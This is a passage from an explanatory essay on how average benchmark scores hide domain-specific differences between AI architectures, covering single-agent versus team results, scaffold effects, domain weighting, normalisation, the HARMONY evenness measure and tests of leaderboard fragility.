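# Benchmarks of AI architectures and the domain differences that average scores hide

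## What is being compared: architectures, platforms and domains

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, usually by one average score. Two systems with different architectures (that is, built in different ways) may earn almost the same average even though one is much better at financial analysis and the other at step-by-step planning. Anyone choosing a system for a particular job would want to know about such differences and whether the architecture causes them.

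### Items, domains and scores

An item is a scored question or task in a benchmark. A domain is a group of items that share a subject or a structure, and a system's domain score is its average result on those items. When items are marked either right or wrong, the domain score is the fraction the system got right, so 0.6 means it solved 60% of them. An aggregate score combines the domain scores into one number, usually their mean.

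*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things people mean by the share of benchmark items a system gets right. One is how well the system did on those exact items. The other is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers normally care about the second, because their own work is not in the benchmark.

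The table below compares single agents with decentralised teams in four domains. The domain scores come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the same nine language models both as single agents and in teams. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool such as web search, reads the result, and chooses the next action. In a decentralised team, several agents work on one task and debate it as equals. Each score is the mean over the nine models.

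| Domain (benchmark) | One agent | Decentralised team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 0.349 | 0.609 | +0.260 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 0.629 | 0.664 | +0.035 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.318 | 0.347 | +0.029 |
| Planning (PlanCraft) | 0.568 | 0.332 | −0.236 |
| Plain mean of the four | 0.466 | 0.488 | +0.022 |

Nobody who saw only the last row would guess that the team solves about 75% more of the financial tasks than the single agent does, and about 40% fewer of the planning tasks. (Kim and colleagues also tested software engineering and terminal work, on much smaller samples of 20 tasks each.)

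### Three levels of architecture

The word "architecture" can refer to the neural network, to the software around it, or to the way several agents work together.

At the level of the network, an important choice is how the model remembers what it has read. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, describe the two main options. Attention, the mechanism in the transformer networks behind most large models, stores a key and a value (two lists of numbers) for every past token. At each step the network compares a new query with all the stored keys and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. It keeps every token exactly, so the store grows with the text. A state-space layer instead keeps a grid of numbers, S, whose size never changes. At token t it updates the grid by the rule

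S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + v_t B_t

where A_t controls how much of the old content survives and B_t controls how the new value v_t enters. Memory use stays constant however long the text is, at the price of losing detail as the text gets longer. Hybrid models contain layers of both types.

The attention store and the fixed-size memory do different jobs. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrid models read a passage, wiped one of the memories, and then asked a question. With only the attention store left, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an entry in a list or a small dictionary, but they scored zero with only the fixed-size memory. The result was reversed when the models had to follow an earlier instruction to answer in a particular language. They kept 70–80% of their normal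 performance with only the fixed-size memory, but their accuracy fell to about 1% with only the attention store.

Wiping half of a model's memory leaves it in an unnatural state, which could cause some of the collapse. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention store from one passage with the fixed-size memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact from the first passage in the language requested in the second, which is hard to explain by damage alone. The result does not carry over directly to networks without attention, since those have at least some ability to look things up.

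The next level is the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks the agent's loop into steps. The scaffold collects an observation and retrieves relevant memory, the model proposes an action, the scaffold checks it, and a tool carries it out, which changes what the agent observes next. Scaffolds arrange these steps differently. In a reason-and-act (ReAct) loop, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, so it can base each step on the last result. In a plan-then-execute scaffold, the model first writes a whole plan without access to tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

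*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared these two scaffolds and a third, which adds a reviewer, on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two, so some of the gap may be due to the tools.

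Planning style is only one of the choices in a scaffold's design. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examines the code and documents of 70 public agent projects and identifies five recurring areas of decision: subagents, context management, tools, safety mechanisms and orchestration. Their developers call these projects frameworks, platforms, runtimes or products, and researchers often use "harness" for what others call a scaffold.

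The third level is the organisation of agents. Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent if one instance of a model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has two or more such instances, which communicate through messages, a shared memory or a coordinator. In practice, the line between organisation and scaffold is blurry. Starace's third scaffold, for example, has separate parts for planning, acting and reviewing, so it could equally be classed under organisation.

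### What goes into a platform's score

A platform is a complete AI product or framework as a user encounters it, including its model, software, tools and settings. Its score reflects all three levels of architecture plus the model's ability, which depends on training as well as network design. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) is unusually explicit about this, tying each score to one registered configuration that specifies the model, its numerical precision, the version of the serving software, the agent kit, the tools and the resource limits. Changing the serving software, the reasoning setting or the budget makes it a different comparison.

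Public leaderboards rarely include the runs needed to separate the effects of these components. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For most of those models, there is no good way to estimate how much the scaffold contributed to the score. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 14%, though the plausible range for the model's share was 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with far more of this overlap, the model's share was 91%.

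In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as the models. This seems to contradict Bulut's result, but both can be right, because the scaffold's share of the variation depends on how different the models and scaffolds in the sample are. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, whereas Bulut's submissions covered almost three years of progress in models. Someone choosing among a few leading models is probably closer to Zhang and colleagues' setup.

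A platform's score can still help readers choose a finished product, but it can be a poor guide to which component made that product good. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank complete systems and the underlying models. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Attributing performance to the architecture requires a controlled comparison, which changes the architecture while holding the model, tools, prompts and computing budget fixed.

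### Trade-offs between architectures

An architecture-level trade-off arises when the same design feature helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The choice between one agent and several is an example. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, so each step can draw on everything that came before. A team can follow several lines of inquiry at once, but each member sees only part of the information and has to condense what it knows into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information and extra work a "coordination tax". They also gave single agents and teams the same total number of working steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent.

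Their records of individual runs contain examples of this. PlanCraft consists of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator divided the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, though looking it up takes a single step, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third did the crafting. In the financial tasks, the single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and covered too little material, whereas a team could research them in parallel.

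The scores fit this explanation, though a few traces can only illustrate it. All four types of team that Kim and colleagues tested did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft and 57% to 81% better on the financial tasks.

### Two kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks that bear on architecture compare the architectures of the systems being tested. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large example, covers 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and reports results by scaffold as well as by model.

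A newer kind of benchmark tests AI systems as designers of computer architectures. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 20 hardware design problems in five domains, including processor cores, memory systems and accelerators. In one problem, the agent must write the rule a processor's cache uses to decide which data to discard. A simulator then runs the rule on a fixed set of workloads and compares the processor's speed with its speed under a standard rule. A result above 1 means the processor ran faster with the agent's rule.

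Such a result is evidence about the agent's skill as a designer, but says little about whether its own architecture is good. The contestants are also still platforms. One of the four was GPT-5.5 working through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so these scores measure the model and scaffold together, as scores elsewhere do.

### Three readings of a domain gap

A system may score much lower in one domain than in another simply because that domain is harder for all systems. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Across 22 language models, the chemistry questions tended to be harder than those in physics and biology. A low chemistry score is therefore weak evidence that a particular model's design makes it bad at chemistry. Hardy and colleagues point out that difficulty that affects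 all systems equally does not change their ranking, provided that they were all tested on the same items, weighted the same way.

The architecture may also suit one domain better than the other, in which case the gap between domains should differ from system to system. In the table above, the single agent scores 0.250 higher on planning than on web research, while the team scores 0.015 lower. If planning were simply the easier domain, both should have scored higher on it by roughly the same amount. The difference that remains after allowing for each system's overall level and each domain's difficulty is an interaction. It counts as architectural affinity only if it recurs on new items and with other models, and if a controlled comparison traces it to the architecture. An interaction between two commercial platforms could just as easily come from their training data or their tools.

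The gap may also be chance. A system that would solve 60% of some type of task in the long run can easily solve 55 or 65 of a particular hundred, and Kim and colleagues used between 50 and 100 tasks for each model and architecture in these four domains. Averaging over nine models reduces this variation somewhat, but the team's lead of 0.035 on office tasks is still so small that basing a theory on it would be rash. Chance is less of a concern for the swings of about a quarter in finance and planning.

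## What an average keeps and what it discards

A system's score in a domain depends on how good the system is in general, how hard the domain is, how well the two suit each other, and luck. Statisticians write this as a sum:

y_sd = μ + a_s + b_d + c_sd + e_sd

Here y_sd is the score of system s in domain d, and μ is the grand mean, the average over all systems and domains. The system effect a_s is how far the system's average lies above or below μ. The domain effect b_d is how far the domain's average does, so it is negative for a hard domain. The interaction c_sd is what remains of the score after subtracting μ, both effects and the error e_sd, which can come from a lucky draw of items, for example.

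By definition, the domain effects add up to zero over all the domains, and so do each system's interactions. An equal-weight mean over the domains therefore leaves only this:

mean_s = μ + a_s + average error

Averaging across domains cancels the interactions between architecture and domain, however large they are. Two systems with equal means could perform alike in every domain or have opposite strengths and weaknesses, and the means alone would not show which.

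When a benchmark has only one score per system and domain, subtraction leaves the interaction and the error combined. Separating them requires repeated runs or more items.

### A tie between opposites

In Kim and colleagues' results, a single agent and a centralised team nearly tied, averaging 0.466 and 0.463 over four domains. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out work to the other agents and combines their results. The table below splits these averages by domain.

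| Domain | One agent | Centralised team | Domain effect | Team's interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +0.025 | +0.142 |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.621 | +0.160 | −0.003 |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.319 | −0.146 | +0.002 |
| Planning | 0.568 | 0.282 | −0.040 | −0.142 |
| Plain mean | 0.466 | 0.463 | 0 | 0 |

The grand mean is 0.465, and the team's system effect is −0.001. The domain effect for finance is +0.025, because the two systems average 0.490 there. These three terms add up to a predicted score of 0.489 for the team in finance. The team actually scored 0.631, so its interaction there is +0.142. Its interaction is −0.142 in planning and close to zero in the other two domains.

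The single agent's interactions are the same numbers with the signs reversed, as always happens with only two systems, so we cannot tell from them whether the team is good at finance or the single agent is bad at it. Adding the decentralised team lowers the centralised team's interaction in finance to +0.110 and changes the single agent's to −0.174. The centralised team still leads the single agent by 28.2 points in finance and trails it by 28.6 in planning. The 56.8-point difference between those results stays the same whatever other systems are included, so it is often the safer number to report.

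Because the gaps are large and run in opposite directions, the winner depends on how the domains are weighted. If finance has a weight of 0.4 and the other domains 0.2 each, the team wins by 0.497 to 0.443. If planning has the 0.4 instead, the single agent wins by 0.486 to 0.427. Raising the weight of finance from 0.25 to 0.26, with the rest split equally, is enough to put the team ahead.

Choosing which domains to include also sets their weights, since an omitted domain has a weight of zero. If the average left out the planning domain, the team would lead by 0.524 to 0.432. The two smaller benchmarks that Kim and colleagues ran, on software engineering and terminal work, both favour the single agent, and including them gives the single agent a lead of 0.455 to 0.440.

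Averaging over more architectures and domains can hide even more of the differences between them. Across all four kinds of team and all six benchmarks, the mean change relative to the single agent was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5 percentage points.

### When every system swings together

A system's scores can also differ enormously between domains with almost no interaction. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, tested 22 software frameworks for building agents. Every framework ran the same model, GPT-5.2, in the same two roles, with one agent answering and the other checking. The tests were BBH, a mixture of 27 kinds of reasoning problem; GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems; and ARC, a set of school science questions. Two of the frameworks, Agent-zero and Pydantic-AI, got these scores:

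| Benchmark | Agent-zero | Pydantic-AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 89.5% | 90.7% | +1.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 44.2% | 44.4% | +0.2 |
| ARC (science) | 92.6% | 92.7% | +0.1 |
| Plain mean | 75.4% | 75.9% | +0.5 |

Agent-zero's and Pydantic-AI's scores both drop by 48 points from science to maths, so Agent-zero's drop alone doesn't show that its architecture is bad at maths. In the comparison of these two frameworks, GSM8K has a domain effect of −31 points, while the largest interaction in the table is about 0.4 points. In the tie between the single agent and the centralised team, the largest interaction was 14 points.

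More than half of the 22 frameworks have nearly the same profile, scoring about 44% in maths and averaging between 74.6% and 75.9% overall. Rasheed and colleagues attribute the low maths scores to the model's weakness in multi-step calculation. That is hard to believe, because they also cite a score of 40% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. A problem in the shared setup, such as the answer format or the scoring, seems more likely. Either cause would be common to these frameworks, so the low scores are not evidence about any one architecture.

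The opposite mistake is to read too much into large interactions. AutoGen, another of the frameworks, scored 91% in science, 24% on BBH and 5% in maths, but this doesn't show an affinity with science questions. Its agents made so many calls to the model on the harder benchmarks that they used up the available quota, and the runs stopped early. The architecture arguably caused this, since other frameworks needed fewer calls, but the scores depend on the size of the quota and don't show how well AutoGen would have reasoned with a larger one.

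### Weighting by item or by domain

Some benchmarks average over items instead of domains, which weights each domain by its share of the items. Kim and colleagues used 50 financial tasks and 100 in each of the other three domains, so an item-weighted mean would give finance 14% of the weight and the others 29% each. Because finance is the team's best domain, giving it half the weight of each other domain would turn the near-tie into a lead for the single agent, 0.483 to 0.439.

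*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a benchmark from the vendor Kamiwaza with 19 task templates in seven categories and 30 randomised versions of each template. The main score is the share of all items that a model gets right, so each item counts equally. Text search has four templates and file operations has two, so text search counts twice as much.

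Weighting the categories equally would remove that imbalance but leave another. Equal weights are only meaningful if the categories separate domains in a meaningful way, and three of the seven categories involve databases. One of those three is the easiest database task repeated with different instructions for formatting the answer. Database work would have 43% of the weight, about the same as before.

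Item weighting makes most sense when the items are a random sample of the work the reader cares about, because common kinds of work then get more weight. But benchmark designers often choose the number of items for other reasons, especially cost. Kim and colleagues, for example, kept their software engineering and terminal samples small because those tests are expensive to run. With item weighting, these domains would count less toward the final score because their tasks cost more, which would be odd. Weighting by domain avoids this, but it treats all domains as equally important, which they rarely are to any particular user.

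### Simpson's paradox

Pooling items is even riskier if the systems attempted different mixes of them. In the data from Kim and colleagues, the decentralised team beats the single agent on both office tasks (0.664 to 0.629) and web research (0.347 to 0.318). Suppose the single agent had attempted 90 office tasks and 10 web tasks, and the team 10 office tasks and 90 web tasks. At those success rates, the single agent would get about 60% of its items right and the team about 38%. The single agent would look far better overall despite being worse in both domains, because most of its items came from the easier one.

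This is Simpson's paradox, in which one system leads in every group but the other leads in the pooled results. It cannot happen if each domain has the same weight for both systems, because a system that leads in every domain then also leads in the weighted mean. Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tasks, so their comparison avoids this problem.

The risk is greater on a leaderboard where developers submit results for only some of the tasks, or where the organisers drop runs that crash or time out. An agent that crashes mostly on hard tasks would then get a higher average because its remaining tasks are easier.

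Scoring missing results as zero prevents this, but it can understate how well a system reasons. The framework Mastra never completed BBH, and Rasheed and colleagues count BBH as a zero in its mean of 41.1%. Its mean over the two benchmarks for which it has results is 61.6%. The lower figure is reasonable for someone who needs a framework that finishes its work, but it is a poor guide to how well Mastra reasons when it does finish. Rasheed and colleagues publish the completion rate next to the score, which at least lets readers distinguish unfinished work from poor reasoning.

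### Normalisation

Averages also depend on the scale of the scores. Kim and colleagues often report a team's result as a percentage change from the single agent's score. For the centralised team, the changes are +80.8% in finance, −1.2% on office tasks, +0.2% in web research and −50.3% in planning. Their mean is about +7%, even though the team's average score is slightly lower than the single agent's. This happens because a percentage change divides the gap by the single agent's score, which is low in finance and high in planning, so a gap of 28 points is a much larger percentage change in finance.

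The problem is more obvious when the baseline is swapped, because the single agent's scores are on average 14% higher than the team's. Each architecture therefore looks better on average when the other is the baseline. A geometric mean avoids this contradiction. Multiplying the four ratios of the team's score to the single agent's and taking the fourth root puts the team about 3% behind. Swapping the baseline puts the single agent about 3% ahead, so the two results agree.

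Some benchmarks have to rescale their scores because their domains use different units. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, gave AI coding agents seven machine-learning problems, each with a basic training script to improve on. The agents had 40 to 120 minutes per problem and one graphics processor. Some of the results are accuracies, where higher is better, while others are measures of error, where lower is better. The improvement on each task is

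r = (s − b) / b, if higher scores are better

r = (b − s) / b, if lower scores are better

where s is the agent's mean score and b is the score of the basic script. The aggregate score is the plain mean of the seven values of r.

A task with a weak baseline counts for more in the aggregate, even though the seven tasks look equally weighted. The basic script classifies 34% of images and 79% of articles correctly, so an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2.3 times as much to the aggregate in image classification as in text classification. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 gets nearly half of its aggregate score from image classification alone. It finished slightly ahead of Codex running GPT 5.5, by 0.293 to 0.287, although Codex had the better mean score on five of the seven tasks.

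The order even depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Five of the tasks have a maximum score of 1. Restating those scores as the distance from 1, and using the formula for measures where lower is better, puts Codex ahead by 0.433 to 0.431. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so neither order should carry much weight in choosing an agent.

Changing the scale can also create or remove an interaction. When two systems both score close to 100% in an easy domain, the gap between them has to be small, and it may look smaller than the gap in a harder domain for that reason alone. But a rescaling that preserves the order of scores can't change which system leads in a domain. The centralised team leads in finance and the single agent leads in planning, so their interaction would remain on any such scale.

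### Different winners in different domains

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested whether the model with the best overall score is also the best choice for a particular domain. A language model wrote 25 questions in each of four domains, starting from one-line descriptions. Six models answered all 100 questions, and three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored every answer. The table gives each model's rank.

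| Domain | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Code explanation | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Legal analysis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Maths | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| All four together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Three different models come first in at least one of the four domains, and the overall winner comes first in only one. The average Kendall's tau between domains is 0.19. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. At 0.19, the rankings for two domains put roughly six in ten pairs in the same order on average, compared with five in ten by chance.

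With 25 questions per domain, some of this disagreement must be luck. Apartsin and Aperstein checked by redrawing the questions at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recording how often each winner stayed first. Gemini Flash stayed first in legal analysis in almost every draw. GPT-4o mini stayed first in clinical reasoning in 88% of draws, Claude 3.5 Haiku in maths in 85%, and GPT-4o mini in code explanation in only 60%.

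This check covers chance variation among the questions that the model wrote, but not the possibility that the questions are flawed or the judges unreliable. On science and reasoning questions with known answers, the method's most refined version ranked 13 models in nearly the same order as the answer key, with a rank correlation of 0.95. These four domains have no answer key. The three winners also come from the same companies as the three judges, though Apartsin and Aperstein found no consistent favouritism when they looked for it in a related test.

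That related test gives a better reason for caution. On its 40 other clinical reasoning questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.873 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.864. In the four-domain test, GPT-3.5 Turbo came last in clinical reasoning and GPT-4o mini came first. Ranks don't show the margins between models, and models with nearly equal scores can easily change places. The four-domain test is therefore decent evidence that the best model varies by domain, but weaker evidence of the exact order within any domain. It also compares models with different training, so it cannot show that architecture causes the differences.

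### When an average is the right number

Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a general leaderboard would mislead users in three of the four domains. That is true for a user who works in a single domain. But someone choosing one model for all four could reasonably pick Gemini Flash, the overall winner, because it never ranked below third, while both of the other domain winners came fifth in at least one domain.

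For a user with mixed work, a weighted mean can be the right number. For example, a firm's tasks might be 40% financial analysis and 20% each office tasks, web research and planning. If the benchmark's tasks resemble its own, the firm should expect the centralised team to succeed on 49.7% of them and the single agent on 44.3%. The interactions between architecture and domain matter to this firm only through their effect on those two totals. It needs an average with its own weights, which it can calculate if the benchmark's publisher releases the domain scores.

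Averages are also less noisy than single-domain scores. If a system's true success rate is 50%, a score based on 100 independent items has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The mean of four such scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, because the errors partly cancel. For systems like Agent-zero and Pydantic-AI, whose interactions are tiny, averaging adds this precision while discarding almost no information. A reader who chose between those two based on one domain would mostly be responding to noise.

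Users who can use more than one system lose the most by relying on an average. If the firm could send each task to whichever architecture does better in the task's domain, its equal-weight mean over the four domains would be 0.537, about 7 points higher than with either architecture alone. To do this, it would need to identify each task's domain before starting work.

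## Measures of how well an average represents its parts

Many leaderboards show only one number per system, and some benchmarks have no agreed domains. Where domain scores exist, publishing them all would let readers see what an average hides. Several researchers have proposed publishing extra figures beside the average. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces HARMONY, which rates from 0 to 1 how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark.

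### Calculating HARMONY

Uzunoğlu and colleagues start the calculation by splitting the benchmark into subdomains based on the model's predictions instead of the benchmark's labels. For each question, they take the probability that the model gives each possible next token and average it over the positions in the correct answer. Two questions count as similar if these averages are close. A clustering algorithm then groups similar questions, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeping the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups.

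The next step measures how close each subdomain's accuracy is to the mean:

μ = Σ w_i a_i

K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ) / b)²)

Here a_i is the model's accuracy in subdomain i and w_i is that subdomain's share of the items. K_i is 1 when the accuracy equals the mean and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The bandwidth b sets how fast it falls:

b = max(0.02, 1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the accuracies from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the accuracies follow a bell curve.

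Finally, each subdomain gets a share p_i, and HARMONY is the entropy of the k shares divided by its largest possible value:

p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

H is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain's share is close to 1. Because the shares include the weights w_i, the benchmark's composition alone can lower a model's H. If one subdomain has 70% of the items and three others have 10% each, a model with identical accuracy in all four has an H of only 0.68.

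### Validation and results

To test the method, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built benchmarks from known domains such as biology and history, with one domain making up between 30% and 70% of the items. They compared HARMONY computed from the true domains with HARMONY computed from the clusters, and found a correlation of 0.869 pooled over four sources of questions. This is good evidence that the clusters can stand in for real domains when computing HARMONY, but it doesn't test whether HARMONY is a good measure of unevenness.

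The main study covered 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for each model on each benchmark, then took each benchmark's mean and variance across models. They regard a benchmark's average as most trustworthy when the mean is high and the variance low. ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC science questions, did poorly because questions on biological concepts dominate it at the expense of physics, chemistry and geography. HARMONY fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, meaning that larger models performed less evenly, but rose with size in Gemma and OLMo.

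On the college-level subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, five Qwen3 models averaged 0.85 in biology and 0.75 in physics. The models ranked in almost the same order in every biology subdomain. In physics, Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B in relativity and electromagnetism despite trailing by 11 points overall. But the physics test has only about a hundred questions, and Qwen3-4B led by just two questions in relativity and one in electromagnetism.

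Uzunoğlu and colleagues then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing items that were too similar to others, cutting more items from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks that started with high HARMONY. On those that started low, HARMONY rose and accuracy often shifted by a statistically significant amount. The heavier cuts don't explain this difference, because the pattern held when every benchmark lost the same share of items, anywhere from 10% to 50%. A low HARMONY therefore indicates that the average depends heavily on the mix of items. This doesn't necessarily mean that the rebalanced accuracy is correct or that the ranking of models would change.

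### Shape without size

All the profiles below have four equally weighted domains and a mean of 0.7.

| Domain accuracies | Range | Bandwidth b | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.79 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.222 | 0.97 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.297 | 1.00 |
| 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.022 | 0.97 |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.89 |

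In the top row, three of the four accuracies are identical, so the MAD is zero and the bandwidth drops to its minimum of 0.02. The three strong domains are five bandwidths from the mean, and the weak one is fifteen bandwidths away. All four values of K are tiny, but the weak domain's value is so much smaller that the other three domains each get a share of about one third. HARMONY is then log 3 / log 4, or 0.79, as if the benchmark had only three domains.

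In the second row, the accuracies are spread out, so the bandwidth is eleven times wider. K is 0.45 for the outer domains and 0.82 for the inner ones, which gives fairly equal shares and a HARMONY of 0.97.

The bandwidth b grows in proportion to the spread, unless it is at its minimum. If every accuracy moves ten times further from the mean, b also becomes ten times larger and K stays the same, so a 4-point spread and a 40-point spread both get 0.97. A model that is right 90% of the time in two domains and 50% in the other two gets a perfect score, while one whose accuracies all lie between 67% and 71% gets 0.89.

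This also happens with real models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranges from 80% to 92% across the biology subdomains and from 18% to 100% across the physics ones, yet Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a higher HARMONY for physics (0.815) than for biology (0.784). Applying their formula to the accuracies they list gives lower values, but physics still scores higher, at roughly 0.76 to biology's 0.73.

HARMONY is therefore best used to detect a few domains that stand apart from the rest, or a benchmark that one domain dominates. A high value does not guarantee that the average describes each domain well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues considered the variance but rejected it, partly because it depends on the scale of the scores. That dependence is useful for accuracies, which already share a scale, and reporting the standard deviation or the range beside HARMONY would show how large the differences between domains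 are. A fixed bandwidth would also help. With b set to 0.1, the 40-point spread in the second row would get 0.64 and the 4-point spread in the fourth row almost exactly 1, though the choice of 0.1 would need justification.

### Oh's three tests

HARMONY describes one system at a time. Oh (2026), in *Position*, instead asks whether one system's lead over another deserves the label "state of the art". Suppose system A has a higher mean than system B over k tasks, and let δ_t be A's score minus B's on task t. Oh's three tests are:

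effect size = mean of δ_t / standard deviation of δ_t

win rate = number of tasks with δ_t > 0 / k

breakdown point = fewest tasks whose removal ends A's lead / k

When system A has a higher average score than system B, the effect size compares A's average lead with how much its lead varies between tasks. The win rate is the share of tasks on which A beats B. The breakdown point is the share of tasks that must be removed, starting with A's largest lead, before A is no longer ahead. A pair of systems counts as fragile if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the win rate is 0.6 or less, or the breakdown point is 0.2 or less. The fragility rate is the share of pairs that are fragile.

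Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on eight leaderboards and among 14 models on two more. The table shows the percentage of pairs that failed each test.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (knowledge) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
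| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Overall, 52% of the 1,702 pairs were fragile. TabArena tests predictions from data tables, and the best method tends to vary with the kind of data. TSFM tests forecasting, and its two rows cover the same models and datasets. Squaring the errors gives a few badly forecast datasets much more influence, which raises the fragility rate from 62% to 75%.

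On HELM MMLU, Oh also varied the number of models. The fragility rate was 53% among the top ten, 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. The best models are the least securely ranked, which matters because they get called state of the art. This isn't very surprising, since a group of 60 contains many pairs with large gaps in ability. Oh did not repeat this analysis on the other nine leaderboards.

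Adding tasks did not lower the rate either. It was 30% with 7 randomly chosen MMLU subjects and 39% with all 57. This is largely because the effect size is defined by dividing by the variation between tasks, which does not shrink as tasks are added, whereas the uncertainty about the mean does. A fragile lead can therefore be real. Passing the tests is weak evidence that a lead is real. On the speech leaderboard, which has only eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three tests, but only 9% differed significantly on a standard statistical test.

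### Are the thresholds too strict?

Counting a pair as fragile when it fails any one of three tests is bound to produce high rates. Oh replies that the rate measures how often at least one commonly assumed property is missing, and that a model doesn't have to pass all three tests to count as progress. Oh also argues that the thresholds are lenient. The effect-size threshold of 0.2 is conventionally "small", and the win-rate threshold of 0.6 is well below the win probability of 0.75 that earlier work on comparing algorithms recommended. Even with a win-rate threshold of 0.5, between 35% and 75% of pairs are fragile, depending on the leaderboard.

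This mostly answers the objection, but Oh overstates one point by writing that all ten rates stay above 50% under the most lenient thresholds. Four start below 50%, and relaxing a threshold can only lower them.

If the leads on individual tasks follow a bell curve, the breakdown threshold is the strictest of the three. A breakdown point of 0.2 then corresponds to an effect size of about 0.35 and a win rate of about 64%, so any pair that passes the breakdown test would also pass the other two. The table fits this fairly well, since the breakdown test alone accounts for nearly all the fragile pairs on most of the leaderboards.

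### The tests on one agent and a team

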